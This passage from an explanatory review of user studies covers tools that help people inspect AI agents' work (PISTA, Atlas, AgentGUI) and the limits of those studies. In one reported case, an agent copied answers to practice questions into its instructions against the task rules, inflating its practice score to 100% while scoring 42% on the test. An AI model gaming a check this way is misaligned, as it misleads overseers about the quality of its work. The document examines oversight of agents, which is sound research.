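Some of the hidden problems were in small details of the agent's work. One participant confirmed that the agent had followed the intended plan, then found an implementation error that affected the result. Another discovered by accident that the agent had limited a sample to 20 when it should have been 2,000. A display of only the agent's strategic choices would not have shown either error.

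All 12 participants said they delegated more when they could see that an agent's decisions were relevant to their question, and less when they couldn't. One participant's agent sometimes laid out its options with reasons, and the participant took its top recommendation about 80% of the time. This participant was willing to rely on the agent, but the interviews couldn't establish how good the recommendations were, so it's unclear whether 80% was too much or too little.

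### Pausing a spreadsheet agent at its choices

After the warehouse test, Sabouri and colleagues built a fuller spreadsheet agent called PISTA and had to decide how large its steps should be. Participants had found very small steps tedious, but steps that bundled many operations were hard to check. PISTA therefore pauses when it changes the data or the calculations, or when it makes a choice that affects later steps, such as whether to use a pivot table or formulas. It groups all the smaller operations needed for that change or choice into one step.

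At each pause, the user sees what the agent did and why, along with the formula and the cells it reads and writes. If one lookup formula fills 500 cells, she can check the formula once. The researchers describe the underlying problem as a mismatch between the "unit of change" and the "unit of understanding", which is close to what this account calls granularity mismatch.

Before starting work, PISTA lists its planned actions and the assumptions the user may want to change. The user can also ask questions, correct a single step, or branch off to try an alternative without losing the original.

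Sixteen people then did two financial tasks, one with PISTA and one with a version that lacked these features, made its changes directly and summarised them at the end. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants what the agent had done and why, and counted their statements about things such as the steps, the formulas and the agent's mistakes. Participants' explanations averaged 4.4 such statements with PISTA and 2.9 with the other version (p = 0.015).

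This is better evidence than a rating because participants had to produce their own explanations. But the score counts what people mentioned, and PISTA had been showing them formulas and descriptions throughout, so they had more to repeat. Some may have remembered a formula's name without understanding why the agent chose it.

The final spreadsheets were hardly any better with PISTA, meeting 53% of the requirements compared with 50% for the stripped version. Participants identified slightly more problems with PISTA (2.1 per session against 1.75), but this count includes problems that the tool flagged. Their instructions to the agent were much shorter with PISTA (about 13 words against 28) because they could correct one step without restating the whole task.

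People also trusted PISTA more, and one participant said this made thorough checking feel less necessary. That is worrying because almost half the requirements were still unmet. Several participants felt that PISTA worked through the task as they would have. This helped some of them notice when a step wasn't what they expected, but it could also encourage them to assume that the agent will keep working that way.

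The comparison can't show which feature helped, since the researchers removed all of them at once. Of the 16 participants, 15 used the branches, 10 used the explanations at each step, and only 6 used the display of formulas and data. The improvement might have come mainly from the pauses, which give people time to think even if they read nothing.

### Displaying the options an agent set aside

After their interviews, Suh and colleagues built Atlas, a system that shows a run as a tree. The research goal is at the root, and each later node is one turn of the agent's work. Clicking a node opens a card that shows what the agent did, how that was supposed to serve the goal, and the papers, hypotheses or experiments involved.

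The tree also includes directions the agent didn't take. It marks some as deferred, or still open for later, and others as ruled out, with a recorded reason. In the researchers' example, a user notices that the agent found few papers on questions that require combining several pieces of information. He sees in the tree that the agent considered six directions, pursued three, and ruled this one out because the question was too loosely specified for the available literature. A list of completed steps would have omitted this direction because the agent never pursued it. He decides it is worth another look.

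Fourteen researchers tested Atlas on their own research questions. Each submitted two questions, and the same agent investigated both in runs that averaged 84 minutes. The researcher then reviewed one run in Atlas and the other in a standard workspace with a chat panel and a document viewer, with about 20 minutes for each.

The standard workspace's chat log also contained the pursued, deferred and ruled-out options, and participants could ask the agent to summarise anything. Even so, they gave Atlas a median of 6.0 out of 7 for making decisions clear, compared with 3.8 for the standard workspace (p = 0.0002). Median workload on a 20-point scale was 8.8 with Atlas and 12.0 with the standard workspace. Thirteen of the 14 participants preferred Atlas overall.

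Because the log was shared, the comparison suggests that people can miss an alternative even when it is in front of them, and that arranging the same information differently makes it feel much easier to find. Eight participants went on to treat the deferred and ruled-out options as a list of possible next steps in their own research.

But the main results are all ratings, and Suh and colleagues say the study doesn't establish whether Atlas helps people check work more accurately. One of the three questions behind the score for clear decisions asked whether participants could tell which directions the agent had considered but not pursued, and Atlas was designed to show these. The runs in the standard workspace also happened to contain more papers and other items, 190 on average against 151 in Atlas, so participants had more to get through. This could have added a little to the difference in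 workload, though the numbers varied so widely from person to person that it may not have mattered.

One case from a later week-long trial gives some reason to think it might. A participant had gathered from the chat summary that an experiment had run successfully, but the tree showed that the agent had failed to retrieve the intended dataset. However, only six people took part, and most stayed in the chat and did not discover Atlas's other views of the results on their own.

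The alternatives in the tree come from the agent's own account of its work, and its instructions shaped that account. The agent works in cycles of five phases, and in two of them it is instructed to name two or three deferred options unless only one path is plausible. An average run had 16 turns, or about three cycles if each turn covers one phase. These instructions alone would therefore produce roughly 13 to 19 deferred options per run, compared with the actual average of 22.

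The agent may therefore have listed some of the alternatives only because it had to fill in a list. A user who sees three deferred hypotheses beside a chosen one could easily imagine a careful comparison that never took place, and the recorded reasons raise the same questions of faithfulness as any other reasons a language model writes about itself. Their advantage over explanations written only for the reader is that they can affect what the agent does. At the end of each cycle, the agent writes down a question to start the next one, and it reads that question in later phases before choosing a direction.

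During the trial week, two participants looked for the reasoning behind a branch and found only the path taken. Suh and colleagues propose also recording the criteria for each decision. A user who reads "We deferred hypothesis 3" learns about one past choice, while a criterion such as "we test the hypotheses that need no new data first" would also help her with the next choice.

### Looking up facts in a finished run

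The AgentGUI study scored people's answers against a key. AgentGUI displays each agent as a worker at a desk in a cartoon office. Clicking a desk opens several views of the agent's trace, including a feed that separates reasoning from tool use, a chart of how long each activity took, and the commands the agent ran.

*AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which eight people answered 14 or 15 questions about each of two finished traces. The questions covered, for example, how the agent had spent its time, which files it had produced and what had gone wrong. Each person viewed one trace in AgentGUI and the other in the Hermes Dashboard, the existing viewer for that kind of agent. Both viewers contained the same categories of information.

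People took an average of 90 seconds per question with AgentGUI and 145 seconds with the dashboard (p = 0.023). Their accuracy was 93% with AgentGUI and 80% with the dashboard (p = 0.031), though the dashboard's average would have been about 84% without one person who scored 50% with it. The gain in speed was clearest for questions about time (p = 0.008). That is the lowest p-value the test can give with eight people, which means that all eight were faster with AgentGUI on those questions.

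Comparing AgentGUI with an existing dashboard is a tougher test than comparing it with a stripped-down version of itself. But Zhao and colleagues also wrote the questions, and the dashboard's makers might have written ones that favoured different information. The large benefit on questions about how the agent spent its time isn't surprising, because AgentGUI has a chart of this, while dashboard users had to work it out from the times of individual messages.

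The quiz also told participants where to look for the relevant information. That made the test fairer to people new to both tools, but it removed much of the difficulty of real reviewing. Nobody tells a real reviewer that there is anything to find, and the person who discovered the sample of 20 hadn't been looking for it.

### From reviewing past steps to predicting future ones

All of these experiments concern work the agent had already done. PISTA's users explained it, Atlas's users rated how well they understood it, and AgentGUI's users looked up facts about it. None of them had to predict what the agent would do next. When Atlas's users reported more confidence about "next steps", they meant those in their own research.

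The traces in the AgentGUI study show why a good review may not lead to a good prediction. In one task, an agent had to improve the instructions given to a language model that answers medical questions. The agent could practise on one set of questions, and its instructions were tested on a separate set. Zhao and colleagues ran the task twice with the same agent. In the first run, the agent copied answers to the practice questions into its instructions, which the task didn't allow. It scored 100% on the practice set and 42% on the test. In the second run, it started to do the same, noticed, and rewrote the instructions. It scored 40% on the practice set and 45% on the test.

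A user who reviewed only one of the two runs could answer every question about it correctly. They might then expect the agent to cheat again if they had seen the first run, or to correct itself if they had seen the second. To predict a third run, they would need to know why the first two differed, which they can't learn from either trace alone.

Comparing many runs would help. AgentTrails can merge the diagrams of several runs of a task, so that common steps stand out and unusual ones appear as thin side branches. Like the tables of frequent plans that Boggess and colleagues gave their participants, the merged diagram shows how often something happens. To know what to expect in a particular run, a user would also need to know the conditions under which it happens.

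Computers have had some success at predicting single moves. *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (2026) tests statistical predictions of a coding agent's next action at 7,616 points in 488 episodes. A complete prediction must include both the tool and its target, such as a particular file. The agent's next move depended mainly on the latest output from its tools. Predicting what the agent would type into a search was harder than predicting which file it would open.

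If the same information is useful to people, a coding agent's latest tool output would help them predict its next move more than its plan would. But the paper counts all 7,616 actions as decision points, although the agent could have changed subtasks at only some of them. A predictor could do well on average by getting routine file-reading right and still miss most changes of subtask.

Atlas would be well suited to testing people on those changes. Researchers could stop the display at the end of a cycle, ask participants which direction the agent took up in the next one, and check their answers against the rest of the run. Some participants would see only the path so far, while others would also see the deferred options and the reasons for them.

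The deferred options may not be much help by themselves. A user with a list of 22 and no way to rank them would guess the agent's choice correctly about 5% of the time, even if the agent always chose from the list. The question the agent writes for its next cycle might be more useful. Researchers could check this without recruiting participants by counting how often, in the study's 28 runs, the agent did what it had written down.
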